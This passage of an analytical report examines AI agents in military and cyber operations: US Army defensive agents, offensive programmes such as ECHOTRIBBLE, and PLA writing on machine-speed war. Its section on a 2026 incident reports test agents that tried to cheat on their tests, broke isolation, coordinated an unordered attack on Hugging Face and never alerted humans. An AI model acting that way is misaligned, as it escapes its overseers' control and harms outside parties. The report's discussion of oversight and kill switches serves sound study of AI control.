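Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unknown which tasks AI had actually accelerated, how the chains of agents worked, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were. These gaps cast more doubt on the percentages than on the general account, since Anthropic could observe its own product. Its description of people approving the major steps is also more modest than its headline about an attack "largely executed without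 human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the phrase "partially autonomous", which fits the evidence better. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic.

### The Hugging Face incident: coordination without a commander

GTG-1002's agents worked within a structure that people had built for them. In July 2026 a much larger group organised itself while OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack that no person had ordered on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*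 (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat on their tests. They began as equals, but coordinating agents soon emerged. The most prominent early coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all task assignments during its active periods, and the agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts to others. Most agents apparently joined the attack without being told to. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period found that an assignment or a division of labour was among the reasons for only 25, though METR relied on AI agents for this analysis and did not check it closely. The episode closely resembles the unwanted coalition that Tyugu imagined in 2012.

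The agents also developed their own rules of command. An agent could own a task, call a hold or veto another's plan. One agent asked for consent before emailing a stranger and gave up the idea when another vetoed it. Another allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Some agents started signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. None of these rules gave any authority to the people responsible for the agents, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. A commander who lost control of such a group would need a way to stop it that did not depend on its cooperation, such as shutting the agents down or cutting off their access. Removing the coordinators might not be enough, because other agents could take over their role. The incident does not show whether it would be enough. The eleven main coordinators of the attack had all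 stopped by early on 12 July, but many other agents stopped at about the same time, for reasons METR could not establish.

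## The US Army's defensive AI agents

Less than three months before the attack on Hugging Face, the US Army asked technology companies how agents could help defend its own networks. By November 2026 it had some agents working under human supervision and had hired two companies to develop others that could respond to intruders. Most of the public evidence comes from speeches by the officials in charge and from a call for proposals, so it reveals more about what the Army intends than about how well the agents work.

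### A tabletop exercise with 14 companies

On 27 April 2026, executives from 14 companies spent half a day at the Pentagon for AI TTX 2.0, the Army's second tabletop exercise on AI. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined crisis. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* names 12 of the companies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The other two asked to remain anonymous.

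The scenario began in 2027, after a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against US military networks. An adversary used AI to launch repeated waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences. Brandon Pugh, principal cyber advisor to the Secretary of the Army, said they came "arguably faster than a human defender could keep up with", according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

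The executives had two problems to solve, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026): how agents could improve defence across the Army's networks, and how to protect a patchwork of networks and old systems that the Army has modernised unevenly. The second problem limits any solution to the first, because an agent can do little for an old computer that can't send it data or accept its commands.

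Each executive made suggestions, and officers and officials then asked questions, but nobody simulated the attacks. The exercise is therefore no evidence for the tempo claim, which its designers had built into the scenario. It could only help people think about what to do if the claim were true. The companies also had a commercial interest in the answer, and AWS won a share of the first contract work that followed. To test the claim, the Army could launch the same simulated attacks against two groups of defenders, one that needs human approval for each response and one that does not, and compare the damage.

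Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), said that telling defenders to "patch faster" is unrealistic because new AI tools can find and attack vulnerabilities faster than people can repair them. This is mainly a workload problem, because agents could prepare and test 1,000 repairs and leave a person to decide when to install them, unless attacks came so soon that even this short delay mattered.

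Eubank left with 19 points to consider, none of which was a product. One of the biggest was the need for a "risk acceptance continuum", a scale of how much risk commanders should accept from agents in different circumstances. Pugh suggested that the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Eubank also distinguished human speed and machine speed from "organizational speed". If a slow chain of approvals causes most of the delay, as Hap argued, the Army can shorten the chain without letting software make any decisions.

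### Three projects and a task force

After the exercise, Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities and chose three, according to *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. The three make up Project ARDIS, which Army documents call ARDS. The first, Project Griffin, would let agents respond to threats. The second would extend Panoptic Junction, an existing monitoring system, so that it could act on what it finds and use agents to deceive intruders. The third would create automated purple teams, which combine the roles of attacker and defender, to test the security of the Army's network and its suppliers.

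ARCYBER also builds agents of its own through a small unit called Task Force Lexington. By early November 2026 the different efforts had reached these stages:

| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| Running on the Army's network | Panoptic Junction; some Lexington agents, under human supervision |
| Training in a sandbox, an isolated test network | Lexington agents for further roles |
| Under contract for a pilot | Project Griffin's response agents |
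| Planned, with no published date | Deception agents; automated purple teams |

The first two rows are hard to separate because Lexington's agents move from the sandbox to the real network "over time", and ARCYBER has not published a list of which ones have moved.

Panoptic Junction, the oldest of these systems, dates from the Biden administration. FedTech (2025) reported that ARCYBER was expanding it into a 12-month production pilot. The Pentagon also chose it to test using AI to repair vulnerabilities in critical systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Panoptic Junction*.

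Pugh says the system detects malicious activity about 90% of the time, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* relays from the magazine *National Defense*. The figure would be more useful with a false alarm rate. Even if it is accurate, missed attacks would limit what faster responses could achieve. Pugh worries about thousands of autonomous attacks at once. If Panoptic Junction detected 90% of 1,000 attacks, it would miss 100, and no response agent that relied on its alerts could stop those. An enemy who learned which kinds of attack the system tends to miss could also make many more of the attacks resemble them.

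### Task Force Lexington's trainees

ARCYBER set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with about eight to ten soldiers and civilians. Eubank revealed it on 19 August, as DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported. The task force gives each agent the role of a human specialist, such as a host analyst, who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder, or a data engineer, who prepares the information that analysts use. Other agents do office work such as drafting situation reports.

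Some agents are now part of the red team, which attacks the Army's own systems to find weaknesses. Software had a smaller role in 2025, when the Army's red teams were getting GHOSTCREW, a tool that recommended actions and left the final choice to a person, according to FedTech. Lexington's agents also support operations outside the Army's networks, since Eubank says ARCYBER uses them to "attack the network" as well as defend it. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, the command's separate programme for offensive agents.

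Agents are trained like soldiers. In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, Eubank explains that each agent has a job qualification record and is trained to the same standard as people in the same role. A person then watches it work on a mission. If it makes a mistake, it is retrained on the correct method. The task force took about 45 days to produce agents that could follow human workflows.

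Giving an agent a familiar job makes it easier for supervisors to know what it should be doing. But a test designed for people may be a poor test of software. An agent may pass an exam on finding intruders yet fail to recognise that a printer is behaving normally, which a soldier who passed the same exam could probably do. Retraining also makes earlier test results less informative, as AICA's designers recognised, so a retrained agent should have to qualify again.

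ARCYBER has chosen not to use the most advanced commercial models. Eubank cited a lack of rules for governing AI and the price of tokens, the pieces of text by which suppliers usually charge for a language model. Results from the leading commercial models are therefore a poor guide to what Lexington's agents can do.

The number of agents is also unclear. Eubank mentioned 17 "agentic mission elements" in August. DefenseScoop reported that 17 agentic and cyber protection elements search the Pentagon's network every day, but AFCEA listed the cyber protection elements separately, so the 17 may include human teams. An element could also contain one agent or 50.

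By 12 October the task force had "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents. Such teams now consist of people who hunt for intruders on military networks. The agents would include network analysts and others that provide analytic support, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). A team of agents would be vulnerable to the loss of one essential member, like the group of single-function agents in the AICA report. The published roles do not include a coordinating agent, so a human leader may assign the tasks.

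### Who bears the risk

In August Eubank said that people were responsible for all risk. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," he added. ARCYBER could never have agents assume risk, because software cannot answer to a court or lose its command. If an agent wrongly shuts down a hospital's network, some officer has accepted that risk even if nobody approved the shutdown. The command can change when a person accepts the risk, either before each action or once for a whole class of actions.

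People watch an agent perform a routine task, and a governance board inside ARCYBER then decides whether the agent may continue that task without supervision, Riley Ceder reported in *Military Times*. The board might let an agent sort log files alone, for instance, but require approval before the agent disconnects a computer. Eubank wants to loosen the limits gradually as agents learn.

Granting an agent permission task by task is more cautious than declaring the whole agent trustworthy, since an agent that sorts files well may still be bad at disconnecting computers. But the agent's record comes from supervised work, and supervisors may catch an error before anyone logs it. The board would need to know how often people stepped in, as well as how often the final result was right.

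Eubank said in October that all work still had a human in the loop. In August he had described people as "in and on the loop", which may be more accurate. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, each machine team checks in with a human team daily, and people check its work. A daily check alone does not put a human in the loop, because an agent that took one action a minute would take 1,440 actions between checks. ARCYBER may require approval for serious actions and review the rest afterwards, but it has not said publicly which actions need approval.

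Eubank also said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point". This is encouraging but weak evidence. If an agent strayed at random once every 60 days on average, there would still be about a 41% chance of no incidents in the 54 days between Eubank's August and October speeches. His statement also covers only incidents that ARCYBER noticed. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI believed it had isolated them.

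### Two days against six months

Eubank told the October conference that in two days an agent could complete work that took an analytics support officer six months. If the officer worked 40 hours a week for 26 weeks and the agent ran without a break, the agent would take 48 hours to do 1,040 hours of human work, making it about 22 times faster.

This is ARCYBER's own figure, and Ceder's account of it does not give the task, the number of errors or the time people spent checking the result. Even if checking took two weeks, the whole job would take 16 days instead of six months. But a job that once took six months presumably did not need an answer within seconds. The comparison therefore supports the workload version of the tempo claim but has no bearing on whether a person has time to approve a response to an attack.

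The reported gain was smaller for another agent, which a Pentagon team developed with the Army's 101st Airborne Division. It cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, making it a little under seven times faster, according to the team leader in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. This is also a developer's own claim. The gap between the two figures suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

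### Project Griffin: from detection to response

Through Project Griffin, the Army is trying to automate what happens after an alert. In August 2026 it asked companies to propose a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). The call was open for about a week and drew 108 submissions. The Army narrowed the field to ten companies and then two. Pugh expected to announce the winners on 16 October.

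The announcement came ten days later. The Army chose AWS and World Wide Technology, an American technology services company, for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, as MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reported. World Wide Technology will work with another company, Crogl, to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. One of its executives described the result as a prototype, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). Another ARCYBER unit, Task Force Secure, will run the finished capability.

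The call for proposals, which Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces in part, describes roughly this sequence:

1. IRON receives security alerts from the Army's sensors.
2. It examines the context and judges whether each alert is genuine or false.
3. If the activity meets thresholds set in advance, it selects a permitted response.
4. It sends a command to an existing security tool, which carries out the response.
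5. It records every action in a service ticket so that people can check it later.

IRON would be a coordinating agent, but the tools that take its commands include ordinary products such as Microsoft Defender, so the arrangement is a hierarchy with very little independence at the bottom. At first there would be seven kinds of response, from a temporary firewall block to the repair of a vulnerability. The call's justification for the system is that the volume of data delays human analysts, which gives intruders an opportunity. This combines the workload and speed versions of the tempo claim, but the call does not state how long the delay is.

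### What the response agents may do

People would control IRON mainly through its settings. Administrators could adjust the "confidence thresholds" that determine how strongly it responds, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. They could also undo the agent's commands and use a master kill switch to stop pending actions at the higher levels of response within seconds.

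The right threshold for isolating a computer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *C* be the loss from isolating a healthy computer, and *L* the extra loss from leaving an infected one connected. If *p* is the probability of infection, isolation is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* is above *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Suppose that for a server used to direct artillery, *C* is 1 and *L* is 9 in peacetime. IRON should isolate it if the probability of infection is above 10%. In battle, an infection might do three times as much harm, raising *L* to 27, but cutting off a healthy server could now lead to deaths, so *C* might also rise to 27. The threshold would then be 50%. For an office computer that matters no more in battle than before, *C* would stay at 1, and the same rise in *L* would lower the threshold to less than 4%. These numbers are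 invented, but they illustrate a problem with Pugh's suggestion that the Army might accept more risk in a conflict. War can be a reason to give an agent more freedom on some computers and less on others, so a single wartime setting for the whole network would be wrong for some of them.

The thresholds also work only if IRON's confidence is accurate. When its confidence is 90%, it should be right about nine times in ten, including during attacks unlike those in its training.

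The kill switch only stops actions that are still pending. If IRON sent 20 commands a second and the switch took three seconds to work, 60 commands could go out before it took effect. The undo function would have to reverse those. It could easily remove a firewall block, but if the block had delayed an urgent message, removing it would not make the message arrive on time.

The Army has not settled how much IRON may do alone. In August Pugh spoke of agents that would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raised legal and policy questions. In October he described responses "within prescribed parameters" set by people, so that an operator would not have to reach for a keyboard immediately. That would put a human on the loop. At the same conference, Eubank said the main question was still, "Are we as humans ready to let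 the agent actually take action?" The pilot contract was awarded two weeks later, but the announcement did not include a list of actions the agents could take without approval.

A response agent is also a new target. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would make it less secure, and called the Hugging Face attack a "reality check". An enemy could misuse IRON without breaking into it, by making healthy computers look infected so that IRON isolates them. False alerts could also raise the cost of tokens, which Sok has asked companies to keep down. Pugh wants deception agents to waste attackers' tokens in much the same way.

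## US plans for offensive agents: Project IKE and ECHOTRIBBLE

IRON's kill switch and undo function depend on a working link between the agent and its operators. An agent inside an adversary's network may not have one, so its commanders must decide more of its behaviour before they deploy it. US plans for offensive software have divided authority between people and software in two very different ways. Project IKE, a planning system at US Cyber Command, gave people information and left them to decide whether to attack. Through ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme that came to wide attention in October 2026, ARCYBER is seeking agents that find and neutralise targets largely by themselves.

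### From whiteboards to Project IKE

In 2012 DARPA announced a programme nicknamed Plan X, arguing that cyberspace "operates at machine speed, not human speed". But in 2020 the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, described delays that had little to do with machine speed. Cyber teams drew their plans on whiteboards, ran separate programs on separate computers and carried handwritten progress notes to a central desk. Almost every unit could recall a tired hacker leaning on a whiteboard and erasing a battle plan. Shared software could remove these delays without taking any decision away from people.

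The developers first experimented with elaborate displays, hand gestures and holograms. They then turned to the more practical task of running several existing programs in quick succession. Lt. Gen. Edward Cardon, who led the Army's cyber forces from 2013 to 2016, thought this was too modest. He wanted one system that would coordinate all cyber operations and help commanders judge which attacks might work and when.

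In December 2018 the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which turns promising research into usable tools, took over Plan X and renamed it Project IKE. The office told the main contractor, Two Six Labs, to use machine learning to make more predictions. The Pentagon was spending $27 million on the project in 2020 and planned to spend $30.6 million in 2021.

### What IKE displayed and calculated

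Frank Pound, who managed Plan X for DARPA, demonstrated it in September 2018 with made-up data. Charts on two screens showed each cyber team's members and who should report to whom. A commander could click to see a team member's skills and past successes, while side panels showed what was happening on the network. By 2020 IKE usually filled two of the three giant screens in the Joint Operations Center at Fort Meade, Maryland, and recorded every keystroke of the 200 people working below them.

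IKE could express a proposed attack's chance of success as a percentage. Commanders would also be able to give their superiors a figure for the risk of collateral damage, such as the destruction of civilian networks connected to the target. Cardon valued this because his own requests for permission had contained so much guesswork that the answer was often no. But he also said that the Obama administration approved only a handful of offensive operations because it feared political repercussions. Neither figure measures those repercussions, including how the other government would respond.

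IKE's estimates are also hard to check. Suppose it gives each of ten operations a 90% chance of success, and only seven succeed. The estimates could still be right, because accurate estimates would still lead to seven or fewer successes about 7% of the time. The risk of collateral damage is even harder to check, because such damage should be rare. Ten operations would cause none about 60% of the time if the true risk were 5% per operation, and about 35% of the time if it were 10%. A command that approves only a few attacks could wait years to learn which figure is right. Ben Buchanan, then a professor at Georgetown University, warned that people are tempted to treat a number as rigorous just because a computer produced it.

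A single number for collateral damage also cannot show separately how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A commander should not treat a 1% risk of slowing an office website like a 1% risk of cutting power to a hospital.

### How much autonomy IKE's backers foresaw

In 2020 people still decided whether an operation went ahead. IKE could run a string of programs automatically, but only as part of a campaign that people directed. The Center for Public Integrity's sources said IKE was close to performing many of its functions without human intervention. A commander might let the system proceed alone if the odds of success were high enough. This was technically feasible, though nobody was doing it yet.

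A commander who adopted such a rule would make one decision, the choice of threshold, instead of many. The rule would be strange because a high chance of success is not a reason to attack. Some of the operations most likely to succeed would target poorly defended civilian systems.

Cardon's hopes for autonomy grew at DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. The winning system, Mayhem, decided on its own when to attack its rivals and when to repair its own defences. Cardon thought the armed forces would conduct operations by combining such a system with Plan X. During the contest, Mayhem stopped producing attacks and repairs for reasons its team did not understand, though most of the audience did not notice. The team wanted to restart it, but the other competitors refused, and it eventually recovered by itself.

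Two Six Labs also worked on HACCS, a DARPA programme for software that would find and shut down botnets by itself. Jeff Karrels, who ran the division that built much of Plan X, said in 2020 that all of this was "danger close" to becoming a reality. He was describing his own company's products, and the Center for Public Integrity called the technology largely unproven.

Meanwhile the government had found a quicker way to speed up attacks, by shortening the wait for permission without giving software any authority. An order by President Obama had required several steps, including high-level White House meetings, before Cyber Command could attack. In September 2018 President Trump replaced it with one that reportedly let the Secretary of Defense approve certain operations after coordinating with intelligence officials.

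### What the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE

As late as August 2025, the Army's public plans for autonomy in cyber operations were defensive. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, then head of ARCYBER, spoke of autonomous defensive operations as a long-term aim. ECHOTRIBBLE, by contrast, is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, according to a question-and-answer document for contractors cited in Biddle's Intercept article, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026).

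The programme's official name is the Agentic C2 Framework Tool. ARCYBER runs it with its technology centre (ArCTIC) and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia, that connects the Army with companies. On 16 July 2026 a notice on the US government's contracting website called for white papers from companies on a tool that could move through infrastructure by itself, identify threats or targets and neutralise them. Neutralising could mean disabling them permanently or temporarily, or deleting them.

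CFIC's project page adds that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and should work in contested networks, cloud systems and air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. These conditions suggest that the case for autonomy depends more on agents being out of contact with their operators than on speed. An agent in an air-gapped network cannot receive approval, even if there are days to spare. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* relays the weaker, circular justification that the agents need as little oversight as possible to reach the desired level of autonomy.

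Operators would control an agent mainly through triggers, conditions set at the start that determine what it attacks and where. A narrow trigger might name one mail server at an enemy headquarters, so a person would choose the target and the agent would only have to reach it. A broad trigger might cover any computer that appears to control an air-defence radar. The agent would then have to decide which computers fit, and could mistake a civilian airport's radar for a military one. The programme's stated purpose, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets", fits either kind of trigger.

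After launch, the agents are supposed to report back as little as possible and delete themselves when they finish. Silence protects a hidden agent, as Guarino recognised, but it leaves the commander badly informed. If an agent is supposed to disable a radar before aircraft arrive, the commander cannot tell whether it has succeeded or failed as Mayhem did. Self-deletion also destroys any record kept only on the agent, so investigators might be unable to tell whether the agent caused a hospital system to fail. IRON, by contrast, is supposed to log every action it takes.

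The two efforts assign the main decisions as follows:

| Decision | Project IKE in 2020 | ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to start an operation | People, using IKE's estimates | People |
| Which computers to attack | People | The agent, within triggers set by people |
| How to proceed | People, with some automatic sequences | The agent |
| Whether the operation is going well | People, using a constant display | The agent, with little reporting back |

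The agents should also be able to copy themselves to other devices. Commanders could not easily cap the total number of copies, because agents that rarely communicate cannot keep a shared count. They could instead limit each agent. If every agent could make at most three copies, and copying had to stop after four generations, one original agent would lead to at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 copies. The limit would hold without any messages between agents, provided that every copy inherited it correctly. It would not correct a bad trigger, which all the copies would share.

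### One bid out of 65

CFIC and ArCTIC had presented the idea to potential bidders in Augusta on 24 June. According to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Next Web article based largely on CFIC's public records, 43 people attended from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Dakota State University and a US Air Force cyber squadron.

Companies later submitted 65 white papers, and five companies presented their proposals at a virtual event from 6 to 8 October. The assessors picked one proposal on 8 October and told all the companies the status of their bids on 13 October. CFIC did not name the winner. When Stanciuc's article appeared on 20 October, the statement of work and the contract were still to come.

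The published timetable no longer makes sense. Slides from the June event put delivery of a prototype at around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. That would place the start in May, before the bidders had met. There are only 46 days between the choice of a bid and 23 November. If the company needs the full six months, the prototype cannot arrive before April 2027. Alternatively, the company may already have had a product to adapt, or the prototype may be modest.

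### Cyber Command's promise of human control

In April 2026, Cyber Command's first chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, ruled out full autonomy. "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool," he said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. The command, in its first year with dedicated AI funding, was testing different levels of human oversight for offensive and defensive work.

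Novotny also said that existing military rules covered the risk of AI attacking civilian infrastructure, and he saw no need for special ones. He said that if the command trained a model to hack an entire country, the command would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand, and would then "prove it out" by making sure that the model did what it should. He presumably meant the laws of war and the orders for each operation, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities.

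To be 95% confident that an agent strays into a civilian system on fewer than one mission in 1,000, testers would need to run about 3,000 realistic missions in a row without it doing so once. Cyber Command wants to be able to switch between models from any supplier, including Chinese open-source ones. That protects it from disputes with companies, but each switch would require new tests because results from one model are weak evidence about its replacement.

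The wider policy favours speed. On 12 January 2026 the Pentagon launched an AI Acceleration Strategy with seven flagship projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to build and try out agents that would help commanders plan campaigns, manage battles and carry out the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to Help Net Security. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 also includes a pledge on agentic AI.

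Commitments this general can lead to either division of authority. ARCYBER treats the January strategy as a wartime mandate, according to EIN Presswire's *Speed as a Weapon*, a copy of an Army press release. Its example is NimbusAI, software that searches data from the Army's own networks, identifies possible threats and leaves a soldier to assess them and choose a response. This is close to IKE's arrangement, while an agent that carried out the whole kill chain by itself would be closer to ECHOTRIBBLE.

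### Civilian networks and machine judgement

Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, doubts that choosing the right target is enough. "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" he asked. An adversary might route its operations through computers at an American water utility, and an agent that attacked those computers could disable the utility too.

A list of protected hospitals and schools would not solve this problem. If the list included the water utility, the agent would have orders both to spare the system and to neutralise the enemy inside it. Collateral damage would also be harder to estimate if the agent chose its own route. IKE's planners could at least try to estimate the damage from a known sequence of steps. If an agent chose among three routes at each of six points, there would be 3⁶ = 729 possible paths, and a single estimate made before launch would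 have to cover all of them.

Sometimes the civilian system is the intended target. The Pentagon has talked to companies about using AI to find weaknesses in Chinese power grids and utilities, which US forces could disrupt in a conflict, according to Mail.ru's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. This second-hand account does not link the plan to ECHOTRIBBLE. A power grid usually supplies both barracks and hospitals, so a commander would have to decide whether the military gain justified the harm to civilians, and could not rely on a list of forbidden addresses to do so.

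William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, doubts that current AI can make it either. He argues that armed forces trust a 19-year-old corporal with live ammunition partly because the corporal knows enough about the world to sense when he probably shouldn't fire, and he says that publicly available AI lacks this knowledge. Classified systems could be better, though nobody has published evidence that any are.

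David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that it was "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats. He pointed out that AI systems had already knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. Krueger also founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but the attack on Hugging Face supports his point. It is less certain that ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would fail in the same way. The Army wants them to be lightweight, so they may be much simpler programs than the language models in that incident, less able to improvise but also less able to recognise a mistake.

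The safeguard ECHOTRIBBLE would rely on most is a human decision at the start. Stuxnet suggests that this may not be enough, because people planned that operation and chose its target, and the code still escaped onto the internet.

At a conference in October, Pugh responded to general worries about autonomous agents. The Army "can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", he said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, since hostile actors might use it whatever rules the United States adopted. This is a reason for the Army to have capable agents, but it justifies letting them attack without approval only if waiting for approval would make them lose.

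### Can "minimal human oversight" include a human in the loop?

The officials' statements do not currently conflict with the Army's requirements, because nobody has shown that a working ECHOTRIBBLE agent exists. Eubank said in October that all agent work had a human in the loop, but he was describing only what ARCYBER was doing "right now" with Task Force Lexington's agents. Those agents check in with people every day, which ECHOTRIBBLE agents could not do from an air-gapped network.

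Novotny's "never" is a stronger promise because it covers future tools. He spoke for Cyber Command, and ECHOTRIBBLE belongs to the command's Army component, but the promise would mean little if it excluded the Army. Whether an ECHOTRIBBLE agent could meet it depends on the trigger and the link.

With a narrow trigger, a person selects one computer, approves the attack and sends the agent to carry it out. This resembles the homing missile that Directive 3000.09 would class as semi-autonomous, and Novotny could fairly say that a human was in the loop. The agent might still do damage on its way to that computer, so the approval would have to include firm limits on where it may go and what it may change.

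With a broad trigger and no link, the agent picks the computer and attacks it, and nobody can intervene. This is what the Congressional Research Service means by a human out of the loop. To call it anything else, one would have to count the person who wrote the trigger as in the loop for every attack that followed. Novotny's promise would then exclude almost nothing, since somebody always launches the agent.

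Where agents have a communications link, the Army could let them search freely and disable a target temporarily, but require approval before they delete anything. Each request would raise the chance of discovery and might slow the mission, and an agent in an air-gapped network could never delete anything because it could not request approval. ARCYBER would have to accept these drawbacks in its requirements. It did not respond to Biddle's questions, including those about how it would prevent unintended damage.

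## Chinese military writing on machine-speed war and swarms

Pugh warns that hostile actors might use autonomous agents whatever rules the United States adopts, so it matters what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), plan to do with them. PLA officers and scholars have written a great deal about swarms and machine-speed decisions, but most of it concerns drones and other unmanned weapons. They have published very little about software agents in cyber operations.

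### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA calls war built around AI 智能化战争, usually translated as "intelligentized" or "intelligent" warfare. It is the last of three overlapping stages of modernisation. Mechanized warfare replaced human strength with machines, and informatized warfare, from the 1990s, connected weapons and sensors through networks. In intelligentized warfare, AI also takes over some of the thinking. In October 2017, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up this change.

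*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, examined 52 articles that Chinese party, state and military media published between that speech and December 2020. Most of the writers did not define the term. One writer who defined it described using AI to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence", which covers both software that advises officers and software that decides for them. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the PLA had still not released official guidance on the concept.

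Most of the public evidence therefore consists of essays, which foreign readers sometimes mistake for more authoritative documents. The Washington Times (2026) described an article on air warfare as "an internal Chinese military report", although it had appeared in the PLA's daily newspaper. The US Air Force institute that translated the article wrote that it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". That may mean the PLA's leaders find its ideas acceptable, but it does not mean they have ordered anyone to carry them out.

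Bresnick cites earlier research showing that the PLA was buying AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, navigation and target recognition. These purchases are not doctrine, and they don't show whether units use the software or whether it ever acts without approval. Shortly before the PLA's anniversary on 1 August 2026, Xi called for deeper use of AI in planning, command and unmanned weapons, according to Alo's *Počinje rat budućnosti*, a Serbian newspaper article. His call doesn't prove that such systems exist.

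### The argument from speed

Many PLA writers borrow the OODA loop of the American strategist John Boyd, in which a fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster can take the initiative and leave the other reacting. The PLA writers cited by Pollpeter and Kerrigan argue that informatization only sped up the delivery of information, whereas AI would speed up the whole loop. Some expect decision times to fall from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds.

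How much a faster decision helps depends on how long the other steps take. If it takes one minute to find a target, five to decide and ten for a missile to arrive, cutting the decision to one second reduces the total from 16 minutes to just over 11. Cutting it further, to a millisecond, saves less than one more second. The further cut could matter more in a computer network, where the action may be almost instant, but the PLA writers' examples come mainly from missiles and drones.

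Some of the delay is also bureaucratic. 光明网's *着力构建智能作战生态* (2026), a PLA newspaper essay on building an "intelligent combat ecosystem", blames several levels of approval and manual coordination between the services. It proposes an "intelligent hub" that would divide a mission into tasks and assign them, for example by having drones jam the enemy, missiles strike and a reconnaissance aircraft check the damage. The hub would be a coordinating agent with a human in the loop, who would only have to approve the plan. Much of the time saved would come from removing layers of approval, which Hap also proposed for US Cyber Command.

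*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), published by the US National Defense University's press, gives the most systematic picture of the speed argument. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. AI came up in 132 of the articles, or about 36%. He counted 40 on military decisions, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing people's thinking and 10 on understanding the battlefield. Cyber operations were not among these main uses.

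Many of the articles on decisions claim that AI will let commanders act sooner and so win the initiative. Some predict three phases, in which AI first helps commanders learn from past wars, then writes whole operational plans, and finally dominates decisions during the battle. As evidence that the last phase is likely, they cite AI's high scores in American examinations and AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go without studying human games. This is weak evidence about war, because Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, while an enemy hides its forces and plants false information.

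In January 2025 PLA Daily published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, and reject the view that AI only improves existing weapons. They argue that speed and numbers will make autonomous weapons so strong in attack that the best defence may be to strike first, which would make war more likely.

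Rong and Hu also argue that AGI will deter an enemy much less if people keep the authority to fire, but that giving AGI this authority means a machine decides who lives and dies. They conclude that AI must remain under human control, but don't explain how an army could keep both that control and the speed. They mention cyber weapons only briefly, as an earlier technology that many countries expected too much from.

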